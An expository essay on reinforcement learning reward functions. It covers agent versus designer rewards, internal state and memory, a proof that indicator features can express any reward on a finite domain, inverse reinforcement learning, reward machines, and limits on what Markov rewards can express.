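# Reward functions over an agent's internal state and history, and what indicator features can express

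## What a reward function can depend on

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that learn, or work out, how to act from a numerical score. At each step, the agent takes an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives an observation, which may show all or only part of the environment's state. A reward function turns a description of what has happened into a number, the reward, and the agent acts to collect as much reward as it can over time.

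A reward function's domain is the set of things it takes as input. It might contain conditions of the outside world, or it might contain what the agent has observed, done and stored in memory. Textbooks usually describe reward as a signal from the environment, but the mathematics doesn't require this. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) defines reward as a function of the agent's actions and observations. It notes that this definition still covers the textbook case, since a signal from the environment can be part of what the agent observes.

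### A bird, three corridors and a worm

*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) describes a small simulated world that illustrates the basic terms. The agent is a bird on a three-by-three grid. Walls separate the rows into corridors that connect only at the left edge. One worm lies at the right end of one corridor. The bird can move north, south, east or west, or eat. If it eats on the worm's square, the worm disappears, a new one appears at the right end of one of the other two corridors, chosen at random, and the bird is satiated for one step. The rest of the time it is hungry.

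The environment state consists of the bird's square, the worm's location and the bird's hunger. Ignoring hunger, there are 27 states (nine squares times three worm locations). In one version of the task, the bird observes the whole state. In a harder version, it observes the worm only when standing on the same square, so at the left-hand edge its observation is the same whether the worm is in the top or bottom corridor.

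A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in each situation. The return is the reward added up over time. Since an endless sum may be infinite, agents commonly multiply a reward k steps ahead by γ to the power k, where γ, the discount factor, is below 1. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, a second paper from 2010, Sorg, Singh and Lewis set γ to 0.95 for their bird, so a worm six steps away is worth about 0.74 of a worm available immediately. Another way to get a finite value is to average the reward per step over a very long run.

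Planning means computing, from a model of the environment, what each action is likely to lead to. The bird's model T(o′ | o, a) is an estimate of how probable the next observation o′ is after action a at observation o. The bird gets it by counting: the number of times o′ followed, divided by the number of times it tried a at o. It then looks d steps ahead with the recursion

Qᵈ(o, a) = R(o, a) + γ Σ T(o′ | o, a) · max Qᵈ⁻¹(o′, b),

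where the sum runs over the possible next observations o′, the maximum runs over the next actions b, and Q⁰ is just the immediate reward R. The score of an action is thus its immediate reward plus the discounted score of the best continuation, and the bird favours actions with high scores. Six steps of look-ahead suffice in this grid, because the worm is never further away than that. Suppose, however, that the bird can look only three steps ahead, that the worm is five moves off, and that only eating earns reward. Every action then scores zero and the bird wanders at random.

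### History and internal state

The history at a given step is the whole sequence of actions and observations up to that step. In the definition of Lu and colleagues, the policy assigns a probability to each action given the entire history, and the reward depends on the history, the latest action and the observation that follows it. This definition is very general, but no agent of fixed size can keep using the entire history. As Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021) explain in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, a practical agent has bounded memory and bounded computation per step, whereas the history gets longer at every step. The number of possible histories grows even faster. The harder version of the grid has five actions and twelve distinct observations (again leaving hunger aside), which would allow 60¹⁰, or about 6 × 10¹⁷, histories of ten steps if any observation could follow any action.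 The walls rule out most of these, but the growth remains exponential.

A bounded agent therefore keeps a summary. This is its internal state, i, and a fixed rule brings it up to date at each step:

i(t+1) = update(i(t), a(t), o(t+1)).

The new summary depends only on the old summary, the last action and the new observation, so the agent can discard everything else. *Agent-State Construction with Auxiliary Inputs* (2022) lists recurrent neural networks among the common ways to build a rule for updating the summary, but the rule can be far simpler. For example, the bird that cannot see the worm from a distance cannot tell from its current observation which corridors it has already tried. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that the bird's history is informative, because the worm cannot be at any corridor end the bird has visited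 since its last meal. Three marks are enough to record which ends are ruled out. Whenever the bird observes that it is satiated, the rule erases all the marks and then marks the corridor end where the bird stands. Whenever the bird finds an end empty, the rule marks that end too.

Another summary is a set of counters, one per square, each holding the number of steps since the bird last visited that square. Sorg and colleagues use counters of this kind. They let the designer reward the bird for going where it has not been lately, which no function of the current observation alone could do. But the reward cannot depend on anything the summary leaves out. For example, if the bird stores only the three marks, the designer cannot give it a bonus for its tenth worm, because nothing in its memory or observations distinguishes the tenth from the ninth.

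Sorg and colleagues hold the internal state fixed during look-ahead, so the counters do not change while the bird plans. If the bird considers a path that crosses a square it hasn't visited for a long time twice, the plan includes the full bonus for both visits, although in reality the second would earn much less.

### The designer's reward and the agent's reward

The bird's designer wants it to eat worms. The objective reward, Rₒ, is 1 when the bird eats a worm and 0 otherwise, and the designer's score is the long-run average of Rₒ per step. The standard practice is to give the agent this same function. Sorg and colleagues let the designer give the agent a different one, the agent reward R( · ; θ), where θ is a list of adjustable numbers.

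The agent reward matters to the designer only through its effects. Together with the agent's machinery for learning and planning it produces behaviour; the behaviour makes some sequences of environment states more likely than others; and those states determine how much objective reward comes in. Write U(θ) for the result,

U(θ) is the limit, as N grows, of the expected value of (1/N) Σ Rₒ(s(t)) over N steps, given that the agent maximises R( · ; θ).

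The optimal reward problem is to find the θ that maximizes U(θ), regardless of how much agent reward the bird collects. Rₒ and R can also have different domains. In this formulation, Rₒ depends on the environment state, which the designer may be able to measure even where the bird cannot, while R can depend only on what is available inside the agent.

In his doctoral thesis, *The Optimal Reward Problem*, Sorg (2011) notes that the best candidate reward does at least as well as the objective reward, as long as the objective reward is itself a candidate. This is true almost by definition, and it does not promise any gain. Sorg argues that an agent without limits on its planning and learning would gain nothing from a separate reward, because it would already do as well as possible on the objective reward. The case for a separate agent reward therefore rests on such limits. For example, the bird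 looks only three steps ahead, so a bonus for neglected squares can give it a direction where the objective reward gives none. Singh and colleagues pose the same problem for animals, with evolution as the designer, reproductive fitness as the objective reward, and a range of environments in which the animal might find itself.

More recent work uses the same two-level structure outside grid worlds. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) uses language models to write candidate reward functions and searches for the one that produces the agent with the highest score on a separate fitness function. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), an outer process chooses the rewards used to train two AI systems, a solver and an auditor that checks the solver. The human principal values only the behaviour that these rewards produce.

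In the optimal reward problem, the designer deliberately gives the agent a reward that differs from the objective reward, and can measure whether the difference helped. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models a difference that is an error. The designer would like the agent to maximise the true reward, but human preferences are hard to write down exactly, so the agent gets an approximation. The optimal reward problem assumes that the objective reward is right, and Sorg says that he sets aside the problem of finding out what designers want.

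### Three senses of "internal"

A reward that depends on something internal to the agent could depend on at least three quite different things.

One is a memory register, such as the bird's marks and counters. Reward can depend on memory even in an ordinary task. In an example from Dong and colleagues, an agent runs a service station. It earns $1 for each arriving customer and pays $0.50 for each step of fast service while a customer is there. It observes arrivals and departures but not whether a customer is present, so it must remember that one bit to compute its profit.

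An agent's beliefs, or its learned model, differ from ordinary internal state. A belief state is a probability distribution over environment states, for instance "the worm is in the top corridor with probability one half". To update it, the agent needs a model of how the environment works, whereas, as *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) stresses, updating an ordinary internal state does not depend on such a model. The distinction is not sharp, because beliefs are also computed from history, and Sorg's definition of internal state covers any knowledge that experience updates. But the two can go wrong in different ways. A counter that stands at eleven is correct provided its rule ran properly, while the bird's model T can be false even when every count behind it is accurate. In the harder version of the grid, T predicts worms at a corridor end according to how often the bird has met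 one there, even if the bird emptied that end a moment ago. Dong and colleagues separate the two by dividing what an agent stores into a summary of its current situation, its knowledge of the environment, and a remainder for things like an internal clock. In their agent, the reward depends on the summary of the situation and not on the knowledge.

Hunger is also internal in the sense that it is inside the body. Singh and colleagues argue that a learning agent's environment should not be equated with the world outside the animal's skin. They divide the environment into an external part and an internal part, which contains the systems that are inside the animal but outside the part that learns and decides. Satiety belongs to the internal environment. The learner cannot set its hunger to zero by deciding to; it can only choose to eat and then observe the effect, just as it can only choose to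 move and then observe where it is. The boundary between agent and environment therefore depends on what the learner directly controls. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a set of notes on the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, places the computation of reward in the environment for the same reason, because an agent that could alter it at will would have no task.

Singh and colleagues, somewhat awkwardly for this classification, place the bird's recency counters in the internal environment as well. By the test of control they are right to, because the learner can change a counter only by going somewhere. What still separates a counter from hunger is where its value comes from. The history of actions and observations fixes the counter completely. A body can change in ways that leave no trace in that history, and hunger is therefore best treated as part of the environment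 state, which the agent may observe well, badly or not at all. (The "internal rewards" in the title of *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* are a further usage. The phrase there means the agent reward, as opposed to the designer's, whatever that reward depends on.)

### Rewards as weighted sums

Sorg and colleagues write the agent reward in the form

R(i, o, a) = θ·φ(i, o, a) = θ₁φ₁(i, o, a) + θ₂φ₂(i, o, a) + …

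Each φ is a feature, a number computed from the internal state, the observation and the action. Each θ is a weight that sets how much its feature adds to or subtracts from the reward. Once the designer has picked the features, finding a good reward function means finding good weights.

One feature for the bird is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since it last visited its present square. The feature is 0 for a square it visited one step ago, 0.5 after two steps and 0.9 after ten. Another feature is the objective reward. Suppose eating has a weight of 1 and recency a weight of 0.5. Standing on a square after ten steps' absence then gives a reward of 0.45, and eating a worm there gives 1.45. A negative weight on recency would instead make the bird favor squares it visited recently. The sum is linear only in the weights. Each feature can be any function of memory and observation that the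 designer chooses to program, so linearity restricts the reward less than it may seem to.

Reward functions are still written as weighted sums. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a method that helps non-experts turn a task description into a short list of measurable outcomes, which become the terms of the sum. The weights are then fitted to their preferences between pairs of possible courses of events.

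A designer can also use a table instead of clever features. For the bird that sees everything, Sorg and colleagues assign one feature to each pair of observation and action, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others. That makes 135 features, compared with four in their recency version, and each weight is the reward for one pair. They remark in passing that binary indicator features of this kind make the representation completely general, but that claim has to be proved for a specified set of inputs. Even a representation that can express every reward does not settle what an agent comes to value once its reward depends on its own records, beliefs or body.

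## Why indicator features can express any reward on their domain

Sorg and colleagues call the form with binary indicator features "completely general" but don't prove it. The proof is short, and it shows which features must count as indicators for the claim to be true.

Suppose that the internal state, the observation and the action can each take finitely many values. Then there are finitely many triples (i, o, a), say N of them. Number them x₁, x₂ and so on, and give each triple its own feature, so that φₖ is 1 at xₖ and 0 at every other triple. Now take any reward function R on these triples and set each weight to the reward wanted at its triple, θₖ = R(xₖ). At xₖ every feature except the k-th is zero, so

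θ₁φ₁(xₖ) + θ₂φ₂(xₖ) + … = θₖ = R(xₖ).

The same holds at every other triple, so the weighted sum equals R on the whole domain. The indicator features are therefore a complete representation, meaning that their weighted sums include every function on the domain.

The argument works for any function on a finite set, not only rewards, because such a function amounts to a list of values, and here the weights are that list. The result holds only on that set, so no choice of weights can make the reward depend on something the bird's memory leaves out. The proof also covers only the reward function. Whether a reward table can produce any policy is a question for a separate theorem.

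### Eight triples

Take a bird with one bit of memory, which records whether it is hungry or full. It observes either food or no food, and it can eat or move. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 triples. The designer wants a reward of +1 for eating food when hungry, −1 for eating food when full, and 0 otherwise. With one indicator per triple, the weights are simply these rewards:

| Internal state | Observation | Action | Weight |
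|---|---|---|---|
| hungry | food | eat | +1 |
| hungry | food | move | 0 |
| hungry | no food | eat | 0 |
| hungry | no food | move | 0 |
| full | food | eat | −1 |
| full | food | move | 0 |
| full | no food | eat | 0 |
| full | no food | move | 0 |

A designer might hope to get by with fewer features. Let h be 1 when the bird is hungry, f be 1 when it observes food, and e be 1 when it eats, and try the sum

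θ₀ + θₕh + θ_f f + θₑe,

where θ₀ is a constant. Compare a hungry bird with a full one when both are eating food. The wanted rewards are +1 and −1, and only h differs between the two cases, so θₕ must be 2. Then compare a hungry bird with a full one when both move away from food. Both rewards should be 0 and again only h differs, so θₕ must be 0. No choice of weights satisfies both.

When food is present, any sum of this kind gives hunger the same effect on the reward whether the bird eats or moves, but the effect should be 2 when it eats and 0 when it moves. The absolute errors at the four triples with food must therefore add up to at least 2, so at least one of them is 0.5 or larger. The sum h − 0.5 achieves this minimum, with an error of 0.5 at all eight triples. It is still a bad reward, because the bird gets 0.5 for every hungry step and −0.5 for every full step, whatever it does. If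 only eating can make the bird full, it does best by never eating.

What the sum lacks is any way for the effect of hunger to depend on the rest of the situation. Products supply it. The product hfe is 1 only when a hungry bird eats food, and fe is 1 whenever a bird eats food. The wanted reward is

R = 2hfe − fe,

which gives 2 − 1 = 1 for the hungry bird with food, 0 − 1 = −1 for the full one, and 0 when there is no food or no eating. The complete set of products consists of the constant 1, the three features themselves, the three pairs hf, he and fe, and the triple product hfe. These eight features can express every reward on the eight triples, because each indicator is a combination of them. The indicator for "full, food, eat", for example, is (1 − h)fe, which multiplies out to fe − hfe.

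### The rank condition

The features form a matrix Φ with N rows, one for each triple, and K columns, one for each feature, where each entry is the value of that column's feature at that row's triple. A list of weights θ produces the list of rewards Φθ, which is a linear combination of the columns. The features are a complete representation if and only if these combinations fill the whole N-dimensional space of rewards, which happens exactly when Φ has rank N, meaning that N of its columns are linearly independent.

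A complete representation therefore needs at least N features. The one-per-triple indicators meet the condition because their matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If K equals N and the rank is N, each reward function has exactly one list of weights. With more features than triples, several lists of weights give the same reward.

Features that take only the values 0 and 1 can easily fail the condition. In the bird example, the constant, h, f and e are all binary, but their matrix has rank 4 and the condition requires rank 8. Adding binary features for "full", "no food" and "move" brings the number of columns to seven but leaves the rank at 4, because each new feature is the constant minus an existing one. For example, "full" is the constant minus "hungry". Features can also fail the condition even if they distinguish all the triples. The values of h, f and e already differ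 between any two of the eight triples, so an arbitrary function of them could produce any reward, but a weighted sum can produce only some rewards.

The features don't have to be binary either. If the triples are numbered x = 1 to 8, the eight features 1, x, x², … , x⁷ also have rank 8, since a polynomial of degree at most seven can pass through any eight values. So Sorg and colleagues' remark is correct for one indicator per input, which is how they build the table in their experiments, but false for binary features in general.

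### What a table costs

The table of 135 weights for the bird that sees the whole grid doesn't include internal state. In the harder version of the grid, there are 60 pairs of observation and action, and the three marks can be in 8 combinations, so a table over triples of observation, action and internal state has up to 480 weights. If the internal state is instead a counter for each of the nine squares, and each counter stops at ten, there are 10⁹ combinations of counter values, and a table over these and the 135 pairs would have about 1.35 × 10¹¹ entries. Many of the combinations can never occur, but too many remain to fill in the table by hand.

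A table over whole histories grows exponentially with their length. For the bird that sees the whole grid, each further step multiplies the number of weights by up to 135. If histories have no maximum length, the proof still holds formally, because only one term of the sum is non-zero at any one history, but the designer would have to supply infinitely many weights. Sorg and colleagues say that the table "would not be feasible" in large problems.

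A table also carries nothing over from one input to another. Suppose the designer learns the weights from examples. Someone rates the triple x with a number r, and the designer moves the weights a little towards agreement:

θ ← θ + α (r − θ·φ(x)) φ(x),

where α is a small step size. With indicators, φ(x) is zero in every position except the one for x, so only that weight moves. After ratings for 134 of the 135 pairs, the last weight is still at its starting value, and every other value would fit the ratings equally well. With the coarse features, by contrast, a rating for one hungry triple changes the weight on h and thereby the reward at all four hungry triples. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether hunger really matters in the same way in all four, and in the example above it does not. Features can spread information between inputs only by ruling out some rewards.

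Sorg and colleagues' method for adjusting the bird's weights during its life is slightly less strict than this. It estimates how the objective reward would change with each weight, and the calculation includes the bird's look-ahead, so a pair's weight can change if the bird considered that pair while planning, even if it never tried it. The weights for pairs the bird has neither met nor considered stay the same.

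A designer who can set the reward for every state separately still has to know which values to choose. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) took a small textbook grid with a goal and a patch of lava, fixed a target policy, and drew a random reward between −1 and 1 for every state. Of roughly 10 million reward functions generated this way, 5,000, or 0.05%, made the target policy optimal. Random search is a crude design method, but the result shows how few of the reward functions that a fully general representation can express may be useful for a given purpose.

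### Continuous domains

On an infinite domain, no finite set of features is complete. With K features, the matrix for any K + 1 inputs has K + 1 rows and only K columns. Its rank is therefore at most K, so some assignment of rewards to those inputs cannot be written as a weighted sum of the features.

The designer can still approximate the reward by cutting the domain into finitely many cells and using one indicator for each, so that the approximation is constant within a cell. This requires a bounded domain and a limit on how fast the reward changes. If R has Lipschitz constant L, the rewards at two inputs a distance d apart differ by at most Ld. If each cell also has diameter at most δ, meaning that no two of its points are further apart than δ, the highest and lowest rewards within a cell differ by at most Lδ. Setting the cell's weight halfway between them keeps the error to at most Lδ/2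 throughout the cell. A reward that climbs at a steady slope L across an interval of length δ has exactly this error at the two ends, so the bound cannot be improved in general. Setting the weight to the reward at an arbitrary point of the cell guarantees only an error of at most Lδ.

The number of cells grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Acrobot, a simulated two-link robot arm, has three actions and a state made up of two joint angles and two joint velocities. Dividing each dimension into ten intervals would give 10,000 cells and 30,000 weights, one for each pair of cell and action. Halving the width of the intervals would multiply both numbers by 16. In their Acrobot experiment, Sorg and colleagues instead used 13 features built from the angles, the velocities, the height of the arm's tip and the objective reward.

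The bound fails for Sorg and colleagues' objective reward, which is 1 when the tip is a full arm's length above the shoulder joint and 0 otherwise. Because this reward jumps at the threshold, it has no Lipschitz constant. A cell that straddles the threshold contains both rewards, so a single weight must miss one of them by at least 0.5, however small the cell is. Cells whose edges follow the threshold would avoid this error, but the designer has to know where the threshold is. Sorg and colleagues include the objective reward itself as a feature, which reproduces the jump exactly with one weight.

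### Linear features in inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function that the behaviour maximises. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, use both representations described here, with a table of rewards when the set of states is finite and a weighted sum of features when it may be infinite. Their main difficulty is that many rewards fit the same policy. A reward of zero everywhere fits every policy, since all policies then do equally well. They therefore prefer rewards under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. A table can represent every candidate reward, while a short list of features excludes most of them, helpfully or not, before any behaviour is observed.

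Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to imitate an expert without settling which reward the expert has. They assume a true reward w·φ(s), with known features φ of the state s and unknown weights w. Because the reward is a weighted sum, so is the expected return of a policy π:

expected return of π = w·μ(π),

where μ(π) lists the expected discounted total of each feature under π. For one-per-state indicators, these totals are discounted visit counts. Now suppose that the learner's totals lie within a distance ε of the expert's. Then their returns differ by at most ε for every weight vector of length at most 1, and so also for the true one.

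The algorithm works towards this match in rounds. In each round, it finds the weights under which the expert beats all the learner's collected policies by the widest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. It stops when the margin is at most ε. Some mixture of the collected policies then comes within ε of the expert's totals. The final weights need not resemble the true ones, and Abbeel and Ng state that they do not guarantee that the algorithm recovers the reward.

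Their experiment divides a grid of 128 × 128 = 16,384 squares into 64 blocks of 16 × 16, with one indicator feature per block. The number of demonstrations they prove sufficient grows slightly faster than the number of features, so with one feature per square it would be more than 256 times as large. However, they generated the true reward from the same 64 blocks. The experiment therefore shows how well the method works when the partition is exactly right, but not how much worse it would do with a bad partition.

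For that case they instead give a bound. If the true reward differs from some weighted sum by at most c at each state, the learner's shortfall against the expert is at most proportional to c. The constant can be large, because an error of c per step can shift the discounted return of a policy by c/(1 − γ), which is 20c when γ is 0.95. For the hungry bird with the three coarse features, c is 0.5, so the possible shift is 10 meals, which is too large for the bound to rule out a policy under which the bird never eats.

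### Choosing the features and fitting the weights

Most of this work takes the features as given, but Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli construct them from the expert's behaviour. If the expert's policy is optimal, no small change to it can improve the return, and this condition restricts the reward function to a subspace. Their algorithm generates features that span this subspace and then searches within it. Features that could express every reward would not help here, because rewards outside the subspace do not fit the expert.

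In *RF-Agent* (2026) and *R²E* (2026), language models write the reward function as a program. *RF-Agent* gives the model earlier reward programs and their training results, including the values each reward component took during training, and the model writes a new program meant to score higher. In *R²E*, one model role only adjusts the numerical scales and smoothness of the best program so far, keeping its core logic. *RF-Agent*'s changes can replace the features themselves, while this adjustment is closer to tuning weights. A program can contain any product or threshold its writer thinks of, so the reward need not be linear. It is still limited by its domain, since *R²E* builds rewards from named environment variables and a program cannot respond to anything those variables leave out.

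Shi and Knox keep the weighted sum, repeating Ng and Russell's argument that linear rewards make the computation feasible and that the features can capture any nonlinearity. The formula 2hfe − fe is a small example of this, but it also points to a difficulty with how Shi and Knox select features. They draw a graph of which measurable outcomes cause which others, and assign a cost to measuring each one. An outcome is covered if the designer measures it directly or if all of its direct causes are covered. Finding the lowest-cost set of measurements that covers every outcome of interest is then the same as finding the lowest-cost way to cut every path from a root cause to an outcome of interest, which standard algorithms do efficiently.

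An outcome can be covered in this sense without being expressible. Suppose the outcome is the benefit of a meal, and its causes are hunger, food and eating. These causes cover the benefit, but the eight triples show that no weighted sum of them equals it. The causal graph shows that the benefit depends on these causes but not how they combine. A designer who follows the method would have to add products of the causes as separate features or measure the benefit itself.

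In Shi and Knox's method, a person compares two courses of events, each described by its feature totals, x and y. If the person prefers x, the weights must satisfy w·(x − y) ≥ 0, which places them on one side of a plane through the origin. The method picks each question so that this plane passes through the middle of the region of weights still possible, so either answer removes a large part of that region. For n features, the number of questions grows in proportion to n log(n/ε), where ε is the tolerance. At that rate, a table of 135 weights would take more than 30 times as many questions as a list of four. The bound comes from established results on this kind of search. Shi and Knox report no experiments with real people, who may contradict themselves or find invented totals hard to compare.

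Features can express every reward over N inputs only if the matrix of their values on those inputs has rank N. Recovering K unknown weights from people's ratings requires a different condition: the feature matrix over the rated examples must have rank K, unless something else is known about the weights. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops a version of this second condition for human feedback. In that paper, the return of a trajectory is a weighted sum of features. This reduces to the ordinary sum of discounted rewards if there is one feature for each possible transition from a state, by an action, to a next state, and the feature's value is the discounted number of times that transition occurs. The features can also be broader concepts, and the evaluator may be wrong about which of them are present.

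In the first example, a child's ratings of four stories depend on four features: rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. The strengths of these features are (1, 0, 0, 1) in the first story, (0, 1, 0, 1) in the second, (0, 0, 1, 1) in the third and (0, 3, 0, 2) in the fourth. The matrix with these rows has rank 4, so the ratings −3, 1, 0 and 4 determine the weights, which are −2, 2, 1 and −1. The child therefore likes non-linear and scary stories and dislikes rule-breaking and moral lessons. Prior knowledge can replace missing data. If we already know that the weight on scariness is the negative of the weight on moral lessons, the third story is unnecessary.

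In another example, a person rates four blocks of code and does not notice that one contains a security vulnerability. The person rates the blocks as if none had a vulnerability, so the vulnerability feature's column in the matrix is all zeros and its weight could be anything. A reward function that rewards vulnerabilities fits the feedback as well as one that penalises them. Lang and Forré show that adding a single block in which the person does notice a vulnerability restores the rank, even if the earlier mistake remains. This works only if the designer knows what the person believed about each block, including the misjudged one.

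## Which histories and goals a reward can capture

A complete table over triples of internal state, observation and action can express a reward function exactly when the reward is the same after any two histories that end in the same triple. The table has one weight per triple, so it must give such histories the same reward. If that is also what the designer wants, the designer can enter each triple's reward as its weight.

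### Coffee on request

*Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) gives an example in which a designer wants to reward a robot for delivering coffee, but only if someone has asked for it. Suppose the robot fetches and delivers coffee in two histories, one where someone asked for it beforehand and one where nobody did. If the environment state covers only where the robot is and whether it has coffee, both histories end with the same action in the same state. A Markov reward depends only on the current environment state, the action and the next state, so it must be the same for both deliveries.

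One bit of memory is enough to separate them. Let m be 1 while a request is outstanding. The update rule sets m to 1 when a request arrives, resets it to 0 after a delivery, and otherwise leaves it alone. If d is 1 when the robot delivers coffee and 0 otherwise, the wanted reward is the product m·d. This is not a Markov reward on the environment state s, but it is one on the enlarged state (s, m). The enlarged state also has well-defined transition probabilities, because m and the latest transition determine m′:

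P(s′, m′ | s, m, a) = P(s′ | s, a) if m′ = update(m, s, a, s′), and 0 otherwise.

Standard planning methods assume a Markov reward, and they work unchanged on the pairs (s, m). The policy must also depend on m, because a policy that depends only on s cannot distinguish cases where a delivery earns a reward from cases where it doesn't.

In the method of Bacchus and colleagues, the designer writes the condition for a reward as a formula about the past, using operators such as "previously", "once" and "since", and an algorithm works out what to store in memory. The formula "coffee delivered now, and requested at some point before" rewards every delivery after a request, so a robot could receive a hundred rewards for delivering a hundred cups after a single request. To reward only the first delivery after a request, the designer can write "coffee delivered now, and as of the previous step, coffee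 had been requested and not delivered since".

The algorithm works because the truth of such a formula depends only on the present and on what was true one step ago. For example, "no delivery since a request" holds now if a request has just arrived, or if it held one step ago and there is no delivery now. One stored truth value, the bit m, is therefore enough. A reward that depends on speed needs more memory. Bacchus and colleagues give a set of formulas that rewards a delivery with r₁ + r₂ + r₃ one step after the request, r₂ + r₃ after two steps and r₃ after three. The agent then needs two bits to record whether the last request came one, two, three or more steps ago.

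### Reward machines

A reward machine combines memory and reward in a single finite automaton (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020, *Reward Machines*). It has a finite set of machine states, a starting state u₀, a rule that determines the next machine state from the current one and the events that have just occurred, and a reward function for each machine state. A separate labelling function determines which events occur in each transition of the environment.

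In their main example, a robot moves around an office grid, picks up coffee when it steps on a coffee square and breaks any decoration it steps on. The machine stays in u₀ until the robot gets coffee and then moves to u₁. If the robot reaches the office while the machine is in u₁, it earns a reward of 1 and the task ends. If it breaks a decoration, the task ends without a reward. Walking into the office thus earns 0 or 1 depending on whether the robot already has coffee, but the reward is Markov on pairs of environment state and machine state, by the same construction as with m.

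Because the designer wrote the machine, the learning method can use it for more than looking up rewards. Suppose the robot walks into the office without coffee. One method by Toro Icarte and colleagues also computes what would have happened if the machine had been in u₁, and adds this hypothetical experience to the data, so the robot can learn the way to the office before it has found the coffee. Combined with tabular Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state from experience, the method still converges to an optimal policy as long as the robot keeps trying every action in every state.

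A machine with one state can express any Markov reward. With more states, a machine can express a reward on histories if the reward depends only on which of a finite list of regular expressions the history matches. A regular expression is a pattern built from single transitions by sequence, choice and repetition, such as "anything, then a request, then any number of steps without a delivery, then a delivery". Finite automata recognise exactly these patterns.

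Finite-state machines cannot count without a limit. Suppose the designer wants to reward a delivery exactly when there have been no more deliveries than requests, for any number of requests. A machine with n states must end up in the same state after two of the n + 1 histories that start with 0, 1, 2, … , n requests. Call the numbers of requests in those two histories j and k, with j smaller than k. If k deliveries follow, the last one deserves a reward after k requests but not after j. But the machine goes through the same states during the deliveries in both cases, so it gives the last delivery the same reward.

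If the office never has more than ten outstanding requests, eleven machine states are enough. Similarly, a machine with finitely many states can express the bird's recency feature, 1 − 1/c, only if c is capped. Without a cap, the feature can take infinitely many values for the same move, but the machine can give only finitely many rewards for that move.

### Inferring a machine from behaviour

With reward machines, inverse reinforcement learning has to recover the machine's memory as well as its rewards. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) shows how to do this without observing rewards, events or machine states. The method requires knowing how the environment works and how likely the agent is to take each action after each sequence of environment states, up to some length. If the agent behaves differently in the same environment state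 after two different pasts, those pasts must have led to different machine states. Each such pair gives a constraint, and a satisfiability solver searches for transition rules and event labels that meet all the constraints. A separate step then finds the rewards.

Shehab and colleagues prove that pasts of up to |S|·u² steps are enough for the solver's problem, where |S| is the number of environment states and u is an upper bound on the number of machine states. This comes to 243 steps for an environment with 27 states, like the bird's grid, and at most three machine states. Listing every past of that length is infeasible, and they also describe an active version that requests extensions of trajectories bit by bit.

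Shehab and colleagues call the problem ill-posed because even perfect data fit more than one machine. For instance, a machine may contain two states that do the same job, and behaviour does not reveal the duplicate. The researchers therefore look for a machine with as few states as possible.

The rewards can differ even when the machine states are known. Take the office machine with a discount factor of 0.9, and change the payments to 0.9 for picking up the coffee, −0.1 for each further step of carrying it, 0 for delivering it and −1 for breaking a decoration while carrying it. This looks like a different goal, since delivery now earns nothing. But if the robot picks up the coffee at step p and delivers it at step T, its discounted total is

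0.9 · 0.9ᵖ − 0.1 · (0.9ᵖ⁺¹ + … + 0.9ᵀ⁻¹) = 0.9ᵀ,

which is exactly what the original machine pays. The totals also agree if the robot breaks a decoration or never delivers. Every policy therefore has the same expected return under both machines, and no amount of behaviour can show whether the robot is "really" after the delivery or the pick-up. Toro Icarte and colleagues use changes of this type, known as potential-based shaping, to give a robot earlier feedback and so speed up learning.

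### From reward functions to goals

Instead of starting with a reward on histories, a designer may start with a goal and look for a reward that expresses it. In 2004, Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal. A table can express any reward function, but this does not prove the hypothesis, because there may be goals that no reward function expresses.

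If the goal is for the agent to follow one particular deterministic policy on the environment states, a reward always exists. As *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) notes, the designer can pay +1 whenever the agent takes that policy's action and −1 otherwise. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, study three richer kinds of task:

- a set of acceptable policies, each of which must have a higher expected return than any policy outside the set;
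- a partial ordering of policies from better to worse;
- a partial ordering of trajectories, meaning sequences of states and actions of a fixed length.

"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" considers three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering over policies, and a partial ordering over trajectories. It proves that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the only acceptable policies are always going north, always going south, always going east and always going west.

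The problem already appears with two states and two actions, left and right, in an environment whose transitions ignore the action. Write LR for the policy that goes left in state 1 and right in state 2, and so on for LL, RL and RR. Let d₁ and d₂ be the expected discounted numbers of visits to the two states. Since the actions have no effect on the transitions, d₁ and d₂ are the same for all four policies. With R(s, a) as the expected reward for action a in state s, the returns satisfy

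V(LL) + V(RR) = d₁R(1, L) + d₂R(2, L) + d₁R(1, R) + d₂R(2, R) = V(LR) + V(RL).

If LL and RR both had higher returns than LR and RL, the left-hand side of the equation would be larger than the right, so no Markov reward can express the task. Any reward that makes both LL and RR optimal also makes LR and RL optimal.

This equation can fail when actions affect the transitions, but a more general argument from Abel and colleagues still applies. Changing a suboptimal policy's action in one state at a time can make it optimal without ever lowering its return. If the original policy is acceptable, every policy along the way must be too. Single-state changes must therefore connect the policies in any expressible set of acceptable policies. LL and RR are two changes apart, and every two-step path between them goes through a mixed policy. On a grid, "always north" and "always east" differ on every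 square.

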